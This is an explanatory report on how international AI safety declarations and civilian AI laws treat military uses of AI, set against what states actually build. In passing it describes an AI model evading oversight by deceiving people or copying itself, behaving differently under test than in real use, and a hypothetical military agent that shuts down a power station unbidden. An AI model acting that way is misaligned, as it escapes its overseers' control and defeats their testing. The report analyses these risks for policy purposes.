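# Military AI and International AI Safety Declarations: What States Have Promised and What They Are Building

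## What are AI safety declarations, and what counts as military AI?

AI safety declarations are public statements in which governments say how they think companies and public bodies should develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments have issued them since 2023, mostly at international summits, and none is legally binding. AI safety summit declarations are the general statements from Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The first focused on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and later ones also covered access, jobs and development. Military AI declarations cover how armed forces use AI. They are a US-led Political Declaration of November 2023, a 2025 Paris declaration on human control of weapons, and three documents from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits.

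On 5 February 2026, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles for military AI. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, in New Delhi, the United States, China and Russia all endorsed a general declaration on AI. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists them among the 90 countries that endorsed it, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

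The head of the American delegation told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This conflicts less than it seems to with the American endorsement of the summit's text, which repeatedly describes its schemes as voluntary and refers to respecting national sovereignty. A government that wants no international rules therefore gives up little by joining. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* still called the endorsement noteworthy, because the United States had refused the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. A list of endorsing states doesn't show whether either choice matters for American forces, because that depends on which military uses a text covers and what a government commits to by endorsing it.

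### Five kinds of military AI, and a special case

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once only human thought could solve. This definition is so broad that almost any modern military uses AI somewhere, so it helps to sort the uses by what the software does.

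An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An old example is the Israeli-made Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter. Its design predates the current wave of machine learning, which shows that a weapon can be autonomous with very little AI. The boundaries of the category are still disputed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) notes that more than a decade of talks had produced no agreed definition.

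Decision support systems analyse data and propose targets, plans or courses of action, and a person decides. Palayer and Bruun cite an April 2024 *Guardian* report that Israel had used AI in Gaza to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. Such software does not fire weapons, so on paper it is clearly different from an autonomous weapon, but the difference shrinks if the officer who approves each proposal has only seconds to review it. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, respondents named shorter time for targeting decisions as one of the dangers.

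Intelligence and surveillance software finds things in more material than analysts could watch or read. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, began as an effort to have software identify vehicles and people in drone video. Such software can be hard to separate from decision support, but a workable test is to look at the output. Labeling a truck in an image counts as intelligence, while ranking trucks to strike counts as decision support, even if the same program does both.

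Cyber operations are the attack and defence of computer networks. A typical defensive system monitors a ministry's network, detects an intruder and disconnects the infected machine before a technician has seen the alert. According to Bruun and colleagues' summary, states listed cyber defence among the opportunities AI offers in their submissions to the UN. The ability to find software flaws is equally useful to attackers.

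Logistics and administration cover the remaining uses, such as predicting when a helicopter's gearbox will wear out so that the spare part is already at the base. Mistakes here usually waste money and time. The five kinds describe uses, and one product can serve several of them. For example, a general-purpose language model might both draft supply reports and summarise files on possible targets.

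Diplomatic attention has gone mostly to autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general received the views of 73 states on them in 2024. A year later he asked about military AI other than autonomous weapons, and only 31 member states replied. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Yet many who replied about other uses saw the highest risks in AI decision support for the use of force.

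Nuclear command needs separate treatment because it cuts across the other categories and an error could be irreversible. AI could be used for intelligence, such as identifying a missile on radar, or for decision support, such as setting out options, without having the authority to launch. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reported warnings at a disarmament forum that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with fewer minutes to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Nuclear-armed states have been wary of international texts on the subject. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear arms, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies.

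### Treaties, resolutions and political declarations

A treaty binds states under international law once they join, usually by signing and then ratifying it, often with parliamentary approval. The most relevant treaty here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 agreement to which states can add protocols on particular arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. This happened in November 2026, when the CCW's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should be binding.

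The UN General Assembly decides by vote and no member has a veto, but under the UN Charter its resolutions on arms and security are recommendations that governments are not obliged to follow. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and one on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against both.

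The Assembly can start work within the UN itself. A 2024 resolution instructed the secretary-general to collect the views on military AI described above, and the 2025 one called three days of talks in Geneva for June 2026. Votes also put governments' positions on record, though those positions can change quickly. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed its successor, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration.

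Governments take on less with a political declaration than with a treaty, because they don't have to ratify it and no court can rule on a breach. (The capitalised "Political Declaration" is the US-led text of 2023.) A government endorses a declaration by letting the organisers add its name, and it can do so late. The A Coruña document had 35 endorsers on the day and 40 three weeks later, by RSIS's count, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45.

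A government that endorses a declaration says publicly that it accepts the text and intends to follow it. If it doesn't, other governments can complain and its own parliament can cite the declaration against it, but there is little other enforcement.

Even so, governments take endorsement seriously. Waldersee quotes Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, as saying that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even though the document was non-binding. RSIS treats the endorsements as an indicator of how far states will accept limits on military AI. That seems right, but they are weak evidence of how states behave.

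The wording of a declaration also affects how much a state promises. Governments may agree to "ensure" something, "consider" it or merely "take note" of it, and the last is common in the New Delhi Declaration. The A Coruña document, in the version from REAIM (2026), *invites* states, companies and others to do what it lists, so a state can endorse it and decline most of the list without strictly breaking its word.

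### The law that applies anyway

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds states whether or not they have endorsed anything about AI. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which nearly every state has joined, the later protocols to them, and custom. Three of its duties are directly relevant to AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they believe it to be. These rules are not specific to any technology, so a commander who strikes on a program's advice has the same duties as one who strikes on a scout's. The states in the CCW talks have agreed that accountability cannot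 pass to a machine, but they have not agreed on how much human control the law requires.

Humanitarian law also applies to weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol binds only its members, and the United States, India and Israel are not among them, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews and seldom publishes them. A decision support program that ranks targets is not obviously a weapon, and lawyers can argue over whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. The A Coruña document calls for legal reviews "consistent with applicable international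 legal obligations" but does not settle that question.

### The declarations from 2023 to 2026

| Text | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action (The Hague) | February 2023 | Responsible military use of AI |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI |
| Political Declaration (US-led) | 9 November 2023 | Responsible military use of AI and autonomy |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
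| REAIM Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | 11 September 2024 | Actions for responsible military AI |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Paris declaration on human control | 11 February 2025 | Human control in AI-enabled weapon systems |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | 5 February 2026 | Putting the earlier REAIM principles into practice |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | Access to AI and its economic and social benefits |

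### Three gaps between promise and practice

Critics often say that a government "signed up to safe AI" and then built something dangerous. That complaint can describe three quite different situations.

A coverage gap exists when a declaration's text does not cover a military use of AI. For example, a country might endorse a declaration on autonomous weapons and then buy software that recommends houses for its pilots to bomb. The purchase may be reckless or unlawful, but it does not break any promise in the declaration, because a person still chooses each target.

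An endorsement gap exists when a declaration covers a use of military AI but the state has not endorsed the declaration. For example, a declaration might ask for human control over armed drones, and a country that refused to endorse it might deploy one that picks its own targets. The country's neighbours would have reason for alarm, but they could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

A practice gap exists when a state's strategy or conduct departs from a commitment it has endorsed. It is the only kind of gap that involves a broken promise. For example, a defence ministry might endorse a pledge to test AI systems before using them, then rush an untested one to the front because the war is going badly.

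The three gaps require different evidence. The text of a declaration will usually show whether there is a coverage gap, and the list of endorsers will show whether there is an endorsement gap. Identifying a practice gap requires facts about what an armed force did, and these are often secret. Hedged wording makes practice gaps even harder to identify. Under the A Coruña document, for example, states are asked to share information on their national policies "where consistent with national security", so a government that shares nothing can say that it has complied.

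The following sections sort their evidence by these gaps, and one country can appear under all of them. The United States, for example, has an endorsement gap because it did not endorse the A Coruña document. It did endorse the two earlier REAIM texts and led the Political Declaration, so it is fair to ask whether its practice matches them.

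## Do the AI safety summit declarations cover military use?

The AI safety summit declarations mostly do not cover military use. None of the four general declarations contains a commitment written for armed forces, and a note to the Paris statement limits it to civilian AI. The Bletchley Declaration is harder to classify because it has no such note and some of its wording is broad enough to include armed forces.

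### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Israel and Ukraine, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not refer to defence, weapons or armed conflict. Its nearest reference is the word "peace", which appears in the opening lines among the things AI could improve. The signatories listed areas where AI is already in use, all of them civilian: housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice.

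They described the risks in much more general terms. Frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", they wrote, through "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase refers to a system that does something the people in charge of it did not want. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their definition of frontier AI also includes some "specific narrow AI", if it could cause harm and is at least as capable as the best current models, so a specialised military system could still be covered.

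The commitments are modest. Governments resolved to identify the risks they share, develop policies at home, support an international network of safety research and meet again the next year. They placed the most responsibility on developers, who should test and evaluate their systems. They also asked for more transparency from "private actors" that build frontier models. They did not ask the same of defence ministries that build their own, except by encouraging "all relevant actors" to be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities.

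*AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction the UK government published before it hosted the summit, gives a better idea of whom it had in mind. It sets out two categories of risk. The first is misuse, for example by "a bad actor" who uses AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. That could describe a hostile government, but a few lines later the stated aim is to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors", which points to criminals and terrorists. The second category is loss of control over advanced systems, for which the introduction doesn't specify any kind of user.

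The discussions followed the same pattern. The eight roundtables on the first day covered misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society, and what developers, governments and scientists should do. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants discussing misuse worried that the latest models made attacks slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors", a description that does not fit an army with its own cyber command.

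### One model, three uses

Suppose a criminal group and an army use the same frontier model. The criminals use it to find a flaw in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. The army uses it to rank buildings and vehicles as targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. The army also runs the model as an agent, which carries out a series of steps without waiting for a person, and instructs it to map an enemy's communications. The agent finds a way into a power station and shuts it down without being told to.

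The Bletchley Declaration clearly covers the criminals, because they are intentionally misusing the model in one of the fields that most worried the signatories. They are also the kind of non-state actors that the British paper discusses. The declaration gives the developer a reason to test beforehand whether the model would help with such an attack, and it commits governments to studying the danger together, though it places no obligations on the criminals themselves.

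The target list is much harder to fit under the declaration's terms. The officer is an authorised user, and the model is doing what he asked. Ranking targets is also lawful, as long as the attacks that follow comply with humanitarian law. An army that bombed everything on the list without checking it would be misusing the model in the ordinary sense of the word, but the signatories never defined "misuse", so one would have to turn to humanitarian law to show why. The phrase about control doesn't help much either if the model mistakes a family's van for a rocket launcher, because "loss of control" at the summit meant systems that evade human oversight, not systems that give wrong answers.

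In the remaining, more general statements, the signatories affirmed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and recognised a need to address accountability and "appropriate human oversight". If these statements apply to armies at all, they apply to target lists. But the officer could not learn from them how long to look at each proposal or what to verify before he approves it.

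The agent that shut down the power station fits the declaration far better. It departed from human intent, the problem the signatories described, and that description applies whether a bank or an army was running it. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control also agreed that some decisions "should not be handed to an AI system", but they didn't list any, and the summaries are the chair's record of a discussion, not British policy. Even in this case, the declaration requires little of the army's government, which resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks. An army that adapts a model and connects it to its own tools arguably becomes a developer, with a developer's duty to test, but the text doesn't settle this.

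Whether the declarations cover military use depends on the kind of risk. Misuse depends on who is using a model and for what, and governments are reluctant to describe their own armies as bad actors. Loss of control depends on how the model behaves, so the Bletchley Declaration applies more easily to a military agent that escapes human control than to a model that helps draw up a target list. Yet many of those who answered the UN secretary-general saw the highest risks in decision support for the use of force.

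### Does silence leave armies out?

Those who read the Bletchley declaration's silence on military use as exclusion can point to the circumstances of the negotiations. In August 2023 the British member of parliament Darren Jones predicted, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), that if China came to the summit, as he thought it should, the military side would be "off the agenda". The UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled, and he saw little hope of a global consensus. China did come, and afterwards *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that even the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to have been limited to non-state actors, although many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were worried about China. Its explanation is that the hosts had made a major effort to bring China in and would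 not have wanted an argument between rivals. This is an outside analyst's inference, but it fits Jones's prediction.

Governments could also discuss military AI elsewhere. The United States announced a separate declaration on the subject at about the time of the Bletchley summit, according to a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). There would have been less need for a second declaration if the Bletchley one had already covered military use.

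The contrary argument, that military use is covered, starts from the wording. The signatories affirmed how "AI" should be developed and used, and made no exception for defence. They introduced the list of civilian domains with "including", so it was never meant to be complete. They also put nations first in their list of those with a part to play in AI safety. The British introduction defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from individuals to whole nations. Those harms surely include a strike on the wrong house. When governments wanted a summit text to cover only certain kinds of AI, as in Seoul and Paris, they said so in the text.

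The wording of the Paris limit weakens this last point. A note in the Paris statement restricts it to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so whoever drafted the note believed that Bletchley and Seoul had also been about civilian AI. The note is not conclusive evidence of what governments meant in 2023, because it was written fifteen months later for a summit with a different host, and neither Britain nor the United States endorsed the statement.

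Britain's treatment of its own declaration is better evidence. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems commended the Bletchley text and encouraged the government to apply the declaration's principles to defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) called the principles "well aligned" with the ministry's own ethical principles for AI and promised to "examine options for applying the principles more explicitly" when the ministry next revised its policy. The ministry did not object that the declaration was about something other than defence, but it also did not accept that the declaration already bound it. Two months after the response, the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, told the House that the summit had been welcome "but it did not cover defence". In the debate as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024),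 the defence minister did not dispute this in his reply.

If the declaration had already covered the armed forces, the committee would not have needed to ask for its extension, and the ministry could have answered that it was already complying. The exclusion argument is therefore stronger for ordinary military uses such as the target list, and Bletchley leaves a coverage gap there. It is less clear whether the declaration also excludes loss of control over military systems. A model that escapes its operators' control could endanger people far from any battlefield, and it would be odd if a declaration about that danger did not apply when the operators are military.

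There are reasonable arguments for leaving military use out of such declarations. In its reply, the ministry argued that humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that had worried the Lords, whatever the technology, and that adversaries exploit new international instruments to restrain law-abiding states while ignoring the restraints themselves. On this view, omitting military use from a civilian summit's declaration doesn't authorise anything. The narrow scope may also have helped persuade the United States and China to endorse the same warning about catastrophic harm. But it also meant that the warning included no instructions for their militaries, which are among the most likely to use frontier models.

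### Seoul: models on the market, weapons in the wrong hands

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published both, along with an annex on safety science, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU adopted the ministers' statement. China is not listed among the adopters of either text.

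The leaders wrote mainly about cooperation. They supported the new AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and noted voluntary pledges by AI companies. The ministers described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. They wanted to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures against them. Their two examples of dangerous capabilities were the ability to help "non-state actors" develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and the capability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

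The Seoul statement mentions weapons only in the hands of non-state actors. Governments' own chemical and biological programmes fall under the treaties that ban such weapons, and the ministers reaffirmed the importance of complying with those treaties. They also cited international human rights law, but not international humanitarian law, which an army ranking targets would have to obey.

The second, less conspicuous limit is on the kind of model covered. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and the leaders used nearly the same words for the models whose safety their institutes would work on. A model that a defence laboratory trains for itself and keeps on a classified network is neither. A commercial model that an army buys off the shelf presumably qualifies, at least until the army modifies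 it. It is unclear whether the wording covers a version that a company builds for one defence ministry and sells to nobody else. That version is commercial because the ministry paid for it, but it may not count as "available" if no other customer is allowed to buy it.

The words about evading oversight describe the runaway agent even better than the Bletchley Declaration does, and the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents. But the frameworks they had in mind would apply to the agent only if its underlying model were on the market.

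### The scientific report's scope

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of AI risks, which one would expect to cover military use if they considered it part of AI safety. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was about general-purpose AI. It mentioned that narrow AI has various military applications but put these "outside the scope", on the ground that other forums were dealing with them. As worded, this exclusion applies to a purpose-built targeting system but not to a general-purpose model that an army has adopted.

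The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the scope further, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The remaining risks are criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. No chapter or section is devoted to armed forces.

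States do appear as attackers. Bengio and colleagues reported that "criminal groups and state-associated attackers" were using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, which goes beyond the non-state actors of 2023 and 2024. The report treats a state's use of AI as a threat for others to defend against and does not address how a state should govern its own use. Some of its other findings are still relevant to armies. The report describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, which an officer working through a list of proposed targets has to resist. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This is also a problem for a defence ministry that relies on testing before fielding a model.

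The report could not have filled the coverage gap in any case, because it makes no policy recommendations and governments did not endorse its contents by nominating experts to its advisory panel. It lists China, Israel and Ukraine among the countries that nominated experts, but not the United States.

### Paris: civilian uses only

Of the four general texts, only the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 expressly limits its scope. A footnote restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only". The footnote appears in the draft that went to EU governments three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. It also appears in a later text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which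 gives the number as "over 100". The copy that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published omits the footnote, so someone who read only that copy could take the statement to be as open-ended as the Bletchley Declaration.

The note excludes both the target list and the runaway agent, because an army is using the model in each case. Oddly, the statement also calls for a global reflection on AI governance that includes respect for "humanitarian law", which applies only in armed conflict and which Seoul had omitted. This can be reconciled with the note, since civilian AI can end up in a war zone and the reflection was meant to cover more than the statement itself. But a call for reflection doesn't commit anyone to particular conduct, and an express limit on scope should count for more than one item in a long list of topics.

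The signatories made commitments on other subjects. Founding members started a platform for public-interest AI, and the participants planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They discussed energy use, for the first time at one of these summits. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

Britain refused to endorse the statement, citing national security among its reasons. In February 2025 a spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the "harder questions" that AI raises for national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of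 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

The complaint makes some sense in light of the footnote, since a statement confined to civilian AI could hardly deal with the harder questions of national security. But Britain's own declaration at Bletchley had not dealt with the military questions either. France also offered a separate text on human control of weapons at the Paris summit, and Britain declined that too, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The government may have meant the threat to Britain from hostile states and criminals who use AI, rather than limits on British forces, but its published reasons are too short to tell. The statement could not have restricted Britain's armed forces, because it covered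 only civilian AI, so that cannot be why Britain stayed out.

### More signatories, less about safety

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has by far the most endorsers and the least material on danger. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", or mention defence, weapons or human oversight. In its one paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", the participants called it important to deepen their understanding of unspecified "potential security aspects" and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. Elsewhere they mostly took note of voluntary schemes to share computing resources, train workers or save energy.

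| Declaration | Endorsers | Military content | Main concerns | Main undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | None | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Study shared risks, develop national policies, support joint research |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | Severe risks from frontier AI, including evasion of human oversight | Frameworks for models on the market, work on risk thresholds |
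| Paris, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, on Canada's list | Civil uses only; one mention of humanitarian law | Unequal access, jobs, energy use, information integrity | Public-interest AI platform, job-market observatories |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund on the Belgrade embassy's list; 90 countries on the foreign ministry's | None | Access, skills, energy demand | Take note of voluntary schemes |

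The Seoul declaration had fewer endorsers than Bletchley's and was more precise about the dangers. The sharp drop in safety language came afterwards, in Paris. The record only partly supports the view that this language had to be removed so that more countries could join, since China accepted the warning about catastrophic harm in 2023. The later hosts, France and India, also wanted a different kind of summit, centred on access and economic benefits. In New Delhi, the trustworthiness of AI was one of seven themes. Washington's dislike of international rules probably contributed as well.

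The change weakened the case for applying the declarations to military AI, though it removed little actual protection. Someone who wanted to hold an army to Bletchley could quote its words on control and human oversight and argue that they have no exception for defence. The New Delhi text has no such words. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, and none had to reconsider how it uses AI in war to do so.

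## Why do civilian AI rules leave out defence?

The silence on defence at Bletchley and the footnote in Paris are part of a wider pattern. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and two new United Nations bodies on AI all leave out defence. They do so explicitly, so readers can check how the exclusions apply to particular cases. The European drafters also had a legal reason to exclude defence that the UN did not have.

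### Where the European rules stop

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems to the extent that companies or public bodies supply or use them, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so a contractor that runs a targeting program for an army is exempt, as is the army itself.

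The words "in so far" tie the exemption to each use of a product, not to the product itself, which makes it less narrow than "exclusively" suggests. The law can therefore apply to one use of a piece of software and not to another. The legislators set out the consequences in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the text.

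Suppose a company sells mountain rescue teams a program that spots people in drone video. If an army buys a copy to look for enemy soldiers, the Act does not apply to the army's use, even if the program is unchanged. If the company instead built the program for the army, and a police force borrowed it for a weekend to monitor a protest, the Act would apply to the police because the recital includes temporary use, and they would have to make sure that the program complies. If the company sells to both civilian and military customers from the start, it has to comply with the Act, but the army's use is still exempt.

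The Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model to the public still has those duties if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. A version built solely for the ministry would presumably not be covered.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The United States, Israel and Japan also took part in the negotiations. Under Article 3(2), a state is "not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence altogether.

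In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) added conditions to the security exemption. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, and those that interfere with human rights must also have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. The report's only two sentences on defence cover the origin of the wording and the fact that international law still applies to military AI.

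| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a commercial model | Does not apply to the army's use | Does not apply |
| Police use a military system against ordinary crime | Applies; the police must ensure compliance | Applies |
| A company sells one system to armies and civilians | Applies to the company, not to the army's use | Applies to the civilian uses |
| An intelligence service uses AI to find foreign spies | Does not apply | The state may choose not to apply it |

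Under both texts, then, safeguards take effect when a military system enters civilian life and lapse when a civilian system goes to war.

Most of the legal criticism concerns national security rather than armies. A police force that scans a railway station for a suspected bomber could call its work public security, which the Act covers, or national security, which it exempts. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, calls the two hard to tell apart in practice and argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. According to the version on Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled Article 2(3) only in the final stages of their talks. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption, though more likely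 for surveillance than for weapons.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the convention, calling its security clause a "blanket exemption". This slightly overstates the clause's scope. The commentary also quotes the clause as protecting "national interests", without the word "security", which makes the clause look much wider than it is.

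### The same line at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain". The limit is in the preamble rather than the numbered decisions, but the panel has treated it as binding.

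The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July 2026. It does not address military AI or autonomous weapons, and it cites the resolution as the reason. It also leaves out chemical and biological risks "to the extent that they concern military domain". The panel could therefore consider whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a nerve agent, but not whether it would help a government's weapons laboratory make one.

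The panel still told governments a good deal about security. It described how one frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software flaws, the best models succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The panel pointed out that the same ability helps both people who repair flaws and people who exploit them. It also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

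A military cyber command would find all of this useful for both attack and defence. But the dangerous users the panel named were mostly criminals, "novice private actors" and other non-state groups, as they were in the Seoul statement two years earlier.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went beyond the civilian agenda. *Governing AI in Geneva*, an account by Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace organisation that attended, reports that he said the same technologies increasingly shape military affairs and renewed his call for action on lethal autonomous weapons. Common Dreams quoted him as telling the meeting that such a weapon "must be banned by international law".

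His remarks seem to have had little effect on the result. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation as the recurring themes, but not weapons or armed forces.

Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. Three weeks before the Dialogue, also in Geneva, they met for what Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) called the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" within the UN between civilian and military AI.

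### What the safety institutes test

National AI safety institutes might have covered both civilian and military AI, because they examine the models themselves and not only particular uses. But Britain and the United States, which announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, placed them in civilian departments, Britain's in technology and the American one in commerce.

Both have since moved closer to national security. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI.

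The American institute had defence links before it changed its name. In November 2024 it began chairing a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of security risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign models and to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods.

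These links do not amount to testing models for military use. The institutes examine what an attacker could do with a model, or whether it might escape control. An army that wants to use a model to rank targets needs to know other things, such as how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier in dusty video, and whether tired officers notice the mistake. Neither the British nor the American announcement gave an institute the job of testing for this, so the job stays with the armed forces and their suppliers.

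The institutes publish part of their work. The British one has publicly released its testing software, research and some results on leading models. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents running on the most secure of these models were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. A defence ministry could learn from this finding, but it concerns a model's general weaknesses and is of little help in judging whether a particular military system built on that model is fit to use.

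### Reasons for keeping defence apart

Treaty competence, the power an organisation's members have given it to act, best explains the European exclusions. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states alone. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from the Council's work, and the drafters of the convention copied that wording. Both provisions rest on the older idea that a sovereign state decides for itself how to defend its people.

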